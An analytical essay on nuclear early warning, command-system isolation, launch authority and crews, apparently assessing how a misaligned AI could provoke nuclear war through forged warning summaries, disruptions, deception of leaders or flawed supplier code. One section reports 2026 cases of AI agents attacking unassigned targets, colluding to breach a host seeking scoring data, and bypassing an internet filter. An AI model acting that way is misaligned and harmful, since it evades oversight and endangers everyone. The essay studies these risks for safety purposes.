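In the example, going from calm to crisis raises the odds of attack a thousandfold, as much as a sensor report does. NORAD's Cold War procedures seem to have worked similarly. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so a positive indication from one type of sensor could be enough. Blair also reported that NORAD was so worried about sabotage that it counted an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. Some evidence suggests that in Russia, radar data alone could support an attack warning, perhaps under stricter criteria, and that satellites might matter less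 in a crisis. These accounts describe older arrangements, and current rules are secret.

Combining intelligence with sensor data is reasonable if false signals come at random, but much less so if somebody chooses when to send them, because they then become more likely as tension rises. Suppose the chance of an attack stays at one in a thousand while a crisis raises the chance of a deception that fools both sensors from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Warnings from both sensors then mean about a 9 percent chance of attack, rather than 50. But a crisis also makes a real attack more likely, which makes a warning more credible, and officers will feel this effect much more strongly. A deceiver would therefore send a warning that fits everybody's fears, because it is easier to believe.

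### The cost of distrust

In the crisis example, a leader who accounts for the common cause cannot get above 50 percent confidence from the sensors, even during a real attack. A president who required 90 percent confidence before firing would never launch on warning. This protects well against deception, but it also weakens the threat to launch vulnerable missiles before they are hit, and an enemy might hope to benefit from the hesitation.

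The American military has balanced questioning a launch order against acting on it quickly in different ways for different weapons. According to *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), Pentagon investigators in the 1990s found a weakness in the network that carries launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not give its Minuteman crews the same rule, because they might lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack. Submarine crews had time to question an order because their submarines were hard to find.

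A leader who doubts a warning also has to resist a procedure built for speed. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, who described the system as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". An article at the defense site War on the Rocks calls the launch-under-attack option inadequate, partly because a president may have to decide before anyone knows whether the warning is genuine. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend finding ways to give leaders more time to decide because of cyber threats to early warning systems.

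The best evidence that leaders who distrust their own systems would not rush to fire while they still can is a war game reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). In it, 580 players in 115 teams went through two crises between comparable nuclear powers. The game varied only whether a team's nuclear command network had a cyber weakness and whether the team could exploit one in the other side's. Fear about their own weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage some to delegate launch authority to lower commanders or rely on automation, which would leave fewer people to question a false warning. The game is only indirect evidence about forged warnings, because the players were not heads of state and the scenarios involved attacks on command networks in general.

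### What a deception would have to overcome

A false warning meant to trigger a launch has to get past several checks, and how much those checks have in common matters most.

The most obvious check is whether satellites and radars agree on what is coming, from where and when. Other states' sensors provide a second check. If an ally's officers see empty skies while one country's screens show hundreds of missiles, something is wrong with the screens. This second check only works if somebody asks the other state and gets an answer within minutes.

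Leaders can also contact the supposed attacker. A denial would not settle much, since a real attacker would deny it too, but a conversation could still reveal facts that do not fit an attack, such as senior officials being at home with their families. At a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a panelist argued that the slowness of human diplomatic channels is useful because it restrains escalation.

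The most reliable check is whether warheads arrive, because a common cause inside the warning system can produce false signals but not explosions. A false warning alone can therefore trick a government into war only if the government makes an irreversible decision before the predicted time of impact. A president who trusts the submarines to survive an attack and retaliate can wait half an hour to see whether warheads arrive.

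### Machine learning in early warning

Some specialists hope that machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, could make false warnings rarer. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that AI help with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, partly to eliminate false detections (Tamburrini, 2023, *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*). The United States does not seem to be doing this quickly. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses.

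The case for these programs is that they can process large amounts of data very quickly. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that this might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and that fewer missed attacks would make a first strike less tempting. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, makes the strongest version of the argument in the Federation of American Scientists' report. He writes that American early warning is already highly automated and that new readings can be compared with a record of past missile launches. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest next to that of the existing system. He may be right, but he gives no figures, and the comparison depends on tests that no outsider can see.

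Critics say there is too little data to train on, but they and Long are mostly talking about different things. Decades of missile tests have shown what a launch looks like, but nobody has data on a nuclear first strike or the preparations for one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that a state preparing to strike first may look much like a state preparing to launch under attack because it fears being struck. A learning program could at best report that something was out of the ordinary. So machine learning looks more promising for telling a missile from a reflection than for telling an attack from a frightened enemy's precautions.

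Tamburrini's main objection is brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail badly on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers have made image classifiers mistake a school bus for an ostrich by changing the picture in ways that people hardly notice. He argues that nobody can rule out similar errors in a warning system, whether accidental or deliberately caused. His examples come from image classifiers of the 2010s, and his remark that AI lacks common sense is now dated. A current language model would very likely flag a five-missile first strike as implausible, if only because Petrov's explanation that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles is widely available online. But this would not help against a forgery that showed a plausible number of missiles.

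He also doubts that AI would give leaders more time. A mistake would be so serious that people would have to verify the program's answer, and since such programs are hard to interpret, the checking could use up the minutes saved. Horowitz and colleagues suggest a modest improvement that would help with any kind of software, which is to display what the sensors measured and leave the interpretation to the officer. The Soviet system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov, although its satellites had only measured a flash.

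More accurate sensors help against technical faults but do little against deception. Suppose machine learning made each sensor ten times more reliable, with one false signal in ten thousand. In calm times, matching warnings from two independent sensors would then justify 99 percent confidence, rather than 50 percent. With the one-in-a-thousand common cause from the earlier example, confidence would still be 0.1 percent.

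Combining the sensors could even create a new common cause of error. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI program assigned to integrate all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation contains everything a real attack would. Lin may be wrong about 1979. According to Defense Secretary Brown, the test data were in the display and not in the sensors, so a program that read the satellites and radars directly would have received no sign of an attack. Lin's argument does hold if the program received only the processed data, or if the sensor data were forged.

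Long suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence on the enemy's readiness and submarine patrols to the assessment, which raises a related problem. The assessment would then already reflect the political tension, so a president who adjusted it for the crisis would be counting the same evidence twice.

If a misaligned AI system did this work, it could deceive officers without causing false readings from the satellites or radars, because it would write the summary the officers read. After the 1980 alarms, SAC began comparing NORAD's processed data with the direct sensor feeds. That practice would still expose a false summary, but only if the command posts kept those separate feeds and officers who could read them quickly without the program's help.

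## How far nuclear command systems are cut off from other networks

Officers can check a program's summary against the direct sensor feeds only if the program cannot also alter the feeds. Whether it can depends on how the machines are connected. The common claim that nuclear command systems are "air-gapped", so nothing on the internet can reach them, is close to true for the equipment that launches American missiles but much less true for the rest of NC3. The public evidence consists of American audits, expert interviews and one well-documented equipment failure. The other eight nuclear-armed states have not published comparable audits.

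### What an air gap is

A system with an air gap has no cable, radio or satellite link to outside networks, so data crosses only if a person carries it, for example on a disk or inside a replacement part.

Officials often use the term "air-gapped" more loosely. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes air-gapped systems as those that "do not directly connect to the Internet". Such a system can still share a network with something that does connect. GAO gives the example of weapons that depend on electrical systems that may themselves connect to the public internet.

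Several weaker arrangements also pass for isolation.

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Entry over a network | Anything people carry in, and faults already inside |
| One-way link, which passes data in a single direction | Commands coming in, if the link only sends; leaks, if it only receives | False data, if the link receives |
| Separate networks with shared suppliers | Movement from one network to the other | A flaw that a supplier delivers to both |
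| Links shared with conventional forces | Outsiders with no access to military networks | Anyone already on the shared network, and damage meant for conventional forces |

Even a network that really is cut off can be broken into, though an air gap makes entry slower and dependent on people. In 2008 malicious software got into the US military's classified networks from a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It probably arrived on removable drives. Both cases needed the unwitting help of people on the inside, and Stuxnet also took its makers years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant.

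It also does nothing about false information that arrives by the proper route, such as the moon's echoes at Thule in 1960.

### Which parts are isolated

Launch control is probably the most isolated part of American NC3. Crews in underground launch control centers run the Minuteman missiles through each squadron's own communications system. Much of the equipment is old, which limits what an intruder could do with it. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, think current weapons contain little vulnerable information technology because of their age. Until 2019, part of the network that relays orders to the forces used eight-inch floppy disks.

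The sensors cannot be isolated to the same degree, because their purpose is to take in signals from outside. The early warning radars that Cortino and Murphy list are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland, so some of the data has to cross an ocean to reach an American command post. The sensors also watch for conventional missiles, so more people and systems have a use for their data.

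Communications vary the most in how isolated they are. They run over secure phone lines, undersea cables, aircraft and satellites, using both government and commercial infrastructure. Some links are simple phone lines, and others are highly classified. Encryption can hide a message on a commercial line and help prove who sent it, but it cannot keep the line working.

Planners and the staff who monitor events need wide access to information. They use classified intelligence, reports from field commanders and open sources, according to Cortino and Murphy's summary of the Pentagon's description of the work. A planner on a sealed network may read an assessment based partly on news reports or commercial satellite images.

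The information that reaches national leaders is the least isolated of all. A president has a telephone and a television, and talks to advisers who have both. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 specialists for NTI, several of whom worried about this exposure. One remarked that "you don't have to touch a system to attack it". Others feared that false reports could lead a president to make "good decisions based on bad information". The study records a range of opinions rather than a consensus, and it does not estimate how likely such an attack would be. Still, isolation seems to be greatest near the missiles and weakest near the person who decides whether to fire them, so an AI system trying to cause a war would meet the fewest network barriers around the president.

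### What the auditors found

GAO's 2018 audit is the most detailed public account of test attacks on American weapon systems. GAO read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on systems under development and interviewed nine program offices. Nearly all the major programs tested in those years had flaws that could have stopped the system from carrying out its mission. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and manipulate the system.

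The testers mostly used simple tools and had little time. One team had only 41 hours with its system, whereas a hostile state could spend months or years. But these systems were still in development, so their makers could fix the flaws before anyone relied on the systems, though they did not always do so. In one case they had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

The operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks. On another system the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red. When a team deliberately rebooted a system, its operators did not suspect an attack, because the system often crashed. The officers at the command posts in 1979 and 1980 could compare their screens with a second source of data, but the operators of a single weapon may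 not have one.

GAO found that one system kept out remote intruders but not insiders, who have authorized access, or people who could physically get near it. An air gap offers much the same protection. A misaligned AI that the armed forces had installed would already have an insider's access. GAO also found that program officials found it reassuring that their systems had no direct internet connection, but experts and testers said that programs generally had not understood all the ways information flowed in and out of their systems.

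GAO does not name the systems it examined, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them belonged to nuclear command. It also warns that its examples do not apply to all weapons. The audit is therefore good evidence about how the Pentagon bought and tested weapons before 2018, but only indirect evidence about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, concluded after an 18-month study that the United States could not defend itself with confidence against the most sophisticated cyberattacks (*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, 2013). It judged that protecting every military system was "neither feasible nor affordable", so it wanted to protect the nuclear deterrent first and keep command networks separate. The board also looked for a way to measure how secure a given system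 was and found none. Claims about whether NC3 is safe therefore rest largely on judgment.

In 2017 the Defense Science Board advised that new nuclear systems "should not be networked by default". It also asked for a permanent team, independent of the people who run the systems, to test them by attacking as Russia or China might, including through suppliers and insiders. In 2018 Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis wrote in the Chatham House study *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* that attempted attacks on such systems were relatively likely and becoming more so. They based this on known weaknesses in military technology, not on known attacks on nuclear command.

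Cybersecurity work on the nuclear systems themselves is incomplete. In its current summary of the subject, GAO describes the NNSA's efforts to find and reduce cyber risks to particular weapons as in the early stages. In January, the DoD Office of Inspector General began an audit of how well the department protects high-risk NC3 systems from cyberattack (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The public may never see the full results.

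Governments keep secret how their nuclear command systems are connected, how those systems performed in tests and whether anyone has ever broken into them. This secrecy might hide serious weaknesses or safeguards that would address many of the critics' concerns. The Nuclear Threat Initiative noted in 2018 that no attacks had been publicly disclosed, which is consistent with either possibility.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

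On 23 October 2010, a fault in one of the most isolated parts of the system caused crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming to lose normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*, this was a third of the base's missiles and one-ninth of all American land-based missiles.

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the clearest technical account, based on an interview with an Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas. The squadron had five launch control centers, each of which normally controlled ten missiles. The centers regularly sent each missile an electronic query to check its condition. The queries fell out of step and blocked one another, like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie channel. The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the problem, and moved control of all 50 missiles to a single center.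 Four of the five centers were soon working normally again.

Pessin (2010), in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, reported that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board at one of the centers. Thomas told the Associated Press that the way it was installed might have caused the trouble. The same type of part had failed at two other missile bases in the late 1990s.

Reports disagree about how much still worked. The Air Force said that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, that the crews had several safety, security and command systems throughout, and that there was no danger of an unauthorized launch. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes a report in The Atlantic that the crews could no longer communicate with the missiles at all, and that the fault also affected security features such as intrusion alarms. The Air Force denied that either communications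 or power had failed outright. It had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but its claim that it could still launch the missiles is plausible, because the Navy's E-6B command aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles independently of the underground centers. Troops inspected the missile sites and found no damage or sign of sabotage.

The trouble began inside a dedicated military system, so even a perfect air gap would not have prevented it. Five centers that could take over for one another all had trouble at the same time, probably because of one bad part.

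The crews also took a worrying 45 minutes to fix the problem, while a missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to arrive. The delay was tolerable in October 2010 because there was no crisis and people could drive out to the silos and look. The White House received a briefing only three days later. If the same thing had happened while the United States was expecting an attack, officers might have interpreted an unexplained loss of contact with 50 missiles as part of that attack, much as NORAD's Cold War procedures treated unexplained sensor outages.

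### Breaking a link or forging an order

Almost any fault can block a message, but a false launch order would have to be right in every detail, including its codes, and convince the trained crews who receive it. The Defense Science Board noted in 2013 that changing a few critical bits in a weapon's fire control software can make the weapon useless, but changing a few bits at random will not produce a valid order. Andrew Futter, a British political scientist, distinguishes in *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) between attacks that disable nuclear weapons and attacks that enable their use. He expects states to be more interested in disabling an enemy's weapons.

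Breaking all the links at once would be very hard. Designers have assumed since the 1950s that an enemy would try to cut the president off from the nuclear forces, so they added one route after another. In the 1960s the Air Force had a missile that could broadcast launch orders from the sky if everything on the ground failed. Interference would therefore probably break some links and leave others working, and nobody would know why.

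In the American system, crews who lose contact do not gain permission to fire. They wait, and in this respect a broken link is much safer than a false warning. The danger comes from how leaders might react. A president who fears losing contact with the forces has a reason to decide sooner, or to give lower commanders authority in advance, as some players did in the war game by Schneider and colleagues. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2017 that even a "perception of vulnerability is dangerous and destabilizing" for these forces. It also warned that if cyberattacks could disable conventional weapons, the president might have to consider nuclear use earlier than necessary.

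Officials might also mistake a disruption for the start of an attack. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of NC3 in ways a government takes for an attack on its forces, and possibly blames on the wrong culprit. A misaligned AI would then not need to forge an order. It could cause some failures at a bad moment and rely on frightened people to misinterpret them, though it could not be sure that they would choose war. They might just as easily phone the other government or decide, as the crews in Wyoming did, that the equipment was broken.

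### New equipment, new connections

The United States is replacing much of this system. The first of a new generation of infrared warning satellites was due for launch in 2026, after delays. Evolved Strategic SATCOM satellites will replace those that now carry presidential orders. A successor to the president's airborne command post should be ready in the mid to late 2030s. The Air Force planned to start replacing the Minuteman missiles in 2029, but according to GAO the new missile has gone so far over budget that the Air Force is replanning the program.

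There is a good case for replacing old equipment. It breaks more often as spare parts and the people who understand it become scarce, and the failure of a small part can cause a large disruption, as a faulty chip did in 1980 and a circuit board did in 2010. New systems can also encrypt their internal traffic and record what happens on them, features that GAO's testers found missing or unused in many weapons.

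Newer nuclear systems also use more software. Government Executive's *As America's Nukes and Sensors Get More Connected* (2018) describes an Air Force advisory study of how to prevent anyone from disabling nuclear control networks or making them carry incorrect information. The study's chair, James Chow, said that nuclear systems were "increasingly reliant on cyber-enabled components". Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration expect that warheads entering the stockpile after 2030 may also contain more information technology.

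Cortino and Murphy note that the Pentagon is moving NC3 communications to "internet-like networks" and digital services that it may not have tested under every wartime condition. A network can use the internet's technical standards and remain physically separate from it, so the phrase does not mean that launch orders will travel over the public internet. But a system built from standard parts shares the flaws of those parts, and a person or AI that has learned to attack ordinary networks will find it more familiar than a one-of-a-kind system from the 1970s. GAO warned the Pentagon about this in 2004, when the department was planning military networks based on internet standards.

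The old and new systems will also operate side by side for a long time. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy is extending the life of the E-6B aircraft to 2038, although its successor is in development. GAO pointed out that connecting a secure new system to an insecure old one makes the new system less secure.

The current U.S. satellites that carry nuclear orders also carry protected messages for conventional forces, and the warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. During a conventional war, an enemy could have good military reasons to jam or disable these satellites, and the United States might interpret that as preparation for a nuclear strike. The Space Force plans to move much of the battlefield traffic onto other satellites, which should reduce this risk for the communications satellites.

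Commercial satellites could again increase the exposure of nuclear command systems. Shaw and colleagues report that SpaceX alone has more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, compared with fewer than 500 government satellites in the 1990s, and that the US government increasingly uses the company's military service, Starshield. An attacker would struggle to destroy thousands of satellites, but a single software fault might affect many of them at once because one company builds and runs them all.

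### AI agents that reached outside systems

Most of these audits predate AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, tested an early version in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model attacked targets it had not been asked to attack, through their software suppliers, in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

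Other cases in 2026 involved real systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly after information about how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses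 internet curbs* (2026), an OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The same month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

These cases show that AI developers, like the program officials GAO interviewed, can be wrong about how isolated a system is. They are not evidence that an AI system has gained access to nuclear command or tried to. The systems involved were on the internet, and no public report connects them with nuclear forces. In each case where agents got out of a test or training environment, the barrier was a software setting or filter. A true air gap would have left them no connection to use.

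How much this matters for NC3 depends on what keeps intruders out. If the obstacle is the work of finding flaws, AI agents remove much of it, since they can work around the clock and in large numbers. What GAO's testers found in days or weeks would then be a poor guide to what an AI system could find. If the obstacle is a missing connection, better hacking skill alone does not help, and the AI system would need someone to bring code or hardware across the gap. It might also lack knowledge of old, secret and unusual equipment, because little training data on it is available.

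Isolation protects nuclear command systems least against flaws in the software their suppliers provide. Military systems use commercial and open-source software, and AI programs now write a growing share of the world's code. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. An air gap does not help if maintenance staff install software that already contains a flaw. Inspecting the code before installation would do more to prevent this than the air gap itself. There is no public evidence that an AI system has planted such a flaw in military software.

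## Who can order a launch, and the people who must carry it out

An AI system that cannot forge a launch order might still cause a real one by deceiving the person authorized to give it. How hard this would be depends partly on how many people must agree to the order, pass it on and carry it out, and on what they can find out before they act. Governments publish some of these arrangements and keep others secret. The evidence on how people respond to a nuclear order comes from a few Cold War incidents, some poorly documented, and from experiments with volunteers.

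### Who may give the order

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on a memo that nobody was to release the next bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. President Truman meant the rule as a restraint. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb, and the weapons of the time had no locks to prevent an officer from doing so. The usual justification today is that one person can decide faster than a committee.

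| State | Who can order nuclear use | Publicly known checks on that person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | Advisers have no veto |
| Russia | The president | The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases, but it is unclear whether they must agree |
| China | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Collective on paper, secret in practice |
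| France | The president | The chief of the defense staff passes on the order but has no veto |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | The order goes through senior officers |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister | A second council of officials advises it |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Ministers and military chiefs sit on it, and the military runs the forces |
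| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | None known |
| Israel | Probably the prime minister | The government does not admit to having the weapons |

The written rules may overstate how much power is shared. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, authority rests with a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed country. Outsiders don't know whether the committees in India and Pakistan would debate a launch or approve what their most powerful member wanted. Many accounts say that two of Russia's three briefcase holders must agree to a launch, but Russia's published doctrine says only that the president decides.

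China's move toward launch on warning would make shared decisions harder. A commission that planned to retaliate after an attack would have hours or days to meet. If it had to decide before the missiles landed, its members would have to hand the choice to one person or agree beforehand on what to do.

North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim sole command and lets him use nuclear weapons if he judges that an attack is imminent. It also says that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". Outsiders don't know how this would work, and it may rely on officers with advance orders rather than a computer. Either way, a convincing false report that the leadership was under attack could be very dangerous.

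The best-known Israeli account, in which ministers restrained each other, comes from one witness. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to a minister, recalled decades later that during the 1973 war Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration. He said two other ministers objected and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

A group like that is probably harder to manipulate over several months than one leader, since its members have different advisers and fears. It is less useful against a false warning, because there may be no time to assemble it and its members would all be relying on the same screens. Allies might also have no say in a launch. Truman refused to give Britain a veto over American nuclear use, and NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation only "if time permits".

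### What the codes and locks check

The people physically able to launch a nuclear weapon usually rank far below the person entitled to order the launch, as Lewis and Tertrais (2019) point out in *The Finger on the Button*, their survey of all nine nuclear-armed states. Most safeguards exist to make sure those people act only on a proper order.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authenticating codes, which show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock the missile or warhead. The American president carries a card, known as the "biscuit", with a code that proves his identity to the Pentagon's war room but does not unlock any weapons. The war room then sends the crews a message of about 150 characters with the strike plan, the launch time and further codes. The crews compare some of these codes with a sealed card from their own safe and use others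 to unlock the missiles.

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, protect against theft and crews acting on their own. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as states known to use such controls. British submarine crews need no code from shore to fire, and American crews once needed none either. According to Knight-Boyle, the United States finished fitting its submarine missiles with a coded control device only in 1997. The protection also depends on the people who set the codes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

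Under the two-person rule, nobody can carry out a nuclear procedure alone. Two people may have to turn keys at the same moment or enter separate halves of a code. Some states instead require a second official to verify each step, or send separate orders to the units holding the launchers and the units holding the warheads.

For its land-based missiles, the United States uses a version of this rule that also guards against refusal. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and a crew "votes" to launch when its officers turn their keys together. Two votes are enough to launch, so one rogue crew cannot fire the missiles, but two crews can do so even if the other three refuse.

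The US military also screens people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as heavy drinking or mental illness, and its crews rehearse launches constantly in simulators. Screening reduces the risk that an unstable person will misuse a weapon. Drills make crews quick and accurate, but probably also less likely to stop and consider whether an order makes sense.

If a president orders retaliation because of a forged warning, these safeguards can all work as designed and still let the order through, because nobody who handles the order after the president has to check whether the attack is real.

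### Officers who could question the order

The senior officers who receive the president's order are best placed to object. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, distinguishes cases in which the military alerts the president from those in which the president makes the first contact. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called unexpectedly to ask for a nuclear strike, he would have asked his own operations center what was going on, and then asked the president why they were having the conversation. The officers could take their time, bring in other officials and refuse an illegal order.

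This is a strong safeguard against a president who loses his mind when there is no crisis, but a much weaker one against deception. If a false warning starts the process, the military alerts the president, and the officers who might have objected already believe an attack is under way. If an AI system has spent months making an enemy look aggressive, the president will probably call during a crisis, and the officers will see a reason for the call. Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear policy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was not very worried about a president who "went crazy", but that there is not much protection against one who is erratic in a war.

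Legal review of an order also depends on what people believe. Under the laws of war, harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military objective. Weaver gave the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans, which he considered proportionate if someone could show the lawyers that it would have that effect. Forged intelligence could supply that evidence, and the lawyers would then approve the strike in good faith. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

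Officials have twice tried to add their own check on the president's power to order a launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from President Nixon. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the officers who handle launch orders to call him if one came from President Trump. Neither man had the authority to stop a launch, and both were worried about the president's state of mind rather than the accuracy of what he had been told.

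The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes current proposals for reform as attempts to prevent an unwise first strike. One bill before Congress would restrict the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that in the vast majority of scenarios there would be time to involve several decision-makers. Requiring others to agree to a first strike would help if an AI system were persuading a president to launch one, since the system would have to persuade them too. It would not help against a false warning, because the president would think the enemy had already fired.

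### The crews

Launch crews know much less than the officers above them. Knight-Boyle explains that they have effectively no information about why an order was issued or whether an attack is under way, so they must trust that their superiors did their jobs. Refusing a lawful order can be punished by up to five years of confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know, and Hering answered that he did, because he was a human being. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he lost his career.

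The Air Force had a case for not letting missile officers demand reasons for a launch order. If they could, an enemy might hope that enough of them would never be satisfied, and an officer with no sensor data could not have judged the reasons. But this also means that American missile crews are not a check on a deceived president, and the Air Force did not want them to be. The Navy's rule against immediately carrying out unexpected orders leaves submarine crews more room for doubt.

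Vasily Arkhipov is the most famous example of someone at the launch end who held back. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice explosives to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew was exhausted, the air was stifling, and they had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the torpedo readied. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be on B-59, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

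Popular versions often add a formal vote among three officers in which Arkhipov cast the only "no", but the evidence for that is thin. Orlov told his story about forty years later. Arkhipov's own account puts the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew over it firing warning shots, and another submarine commander from the same mission doubted that Savitsky had meant to use the torpedo. It seems likely that Arkhipov had a calming influence, but much less certain that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The story is still the closest precedent for a crew that nearly acted on a false belief about the outside world. The danger depended on a local commander being able to fire without a code from Moscow, which coded locks would have prevented.

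Another story from the same crisis is more doubtful. John Bordne, who served with an American missile unit on Okinawa, said that on 28 October 1962 his crew received a correctly coded order to launch nuclear cruise missiles. By his account, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, doubted the order because the alert level was too low for war and some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union, so he stalled until it was withdrawn. After the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the account in 2015, other veterans of the missile units said the incident never happened. No public document confirms it. If Bordne was right, this is the only known case of a crew doubting a coded launch order because it looked implausible.

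There is no confirmed case since 1945 of a crew receiving an authentic order to use a nuclear weapon, and so none of a crew refusing one. A crew might unexpectedly refuse, but it would be unwise to rely on that given the crews' training, the voting rule and how little they know.

### Volunteers in the president's chair

If officers and crews would probably carry out the order, much depends on how a president responds to a warning. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace institute (IFSH), built a virtual-reality simulation to study this. Riles writes in *Everyday Ambassador* that participants are sworn in as president and then learn that missiles are on their way. They have 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's page *15 Minutes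 to Save the World*.

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals from September to December 2021. They describe the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. Most participants chose to strike. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a press report reposted by ISPR, Kütt said that the great majority picked one of the three options offered, that most chose an escalatory one, and that very few decided not to respond. Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president might not decide as rationally as American nuclear planning assumes. In 2025 they released *Nuclear Biscuit*, a dataset with transcripts of what participants did and said.

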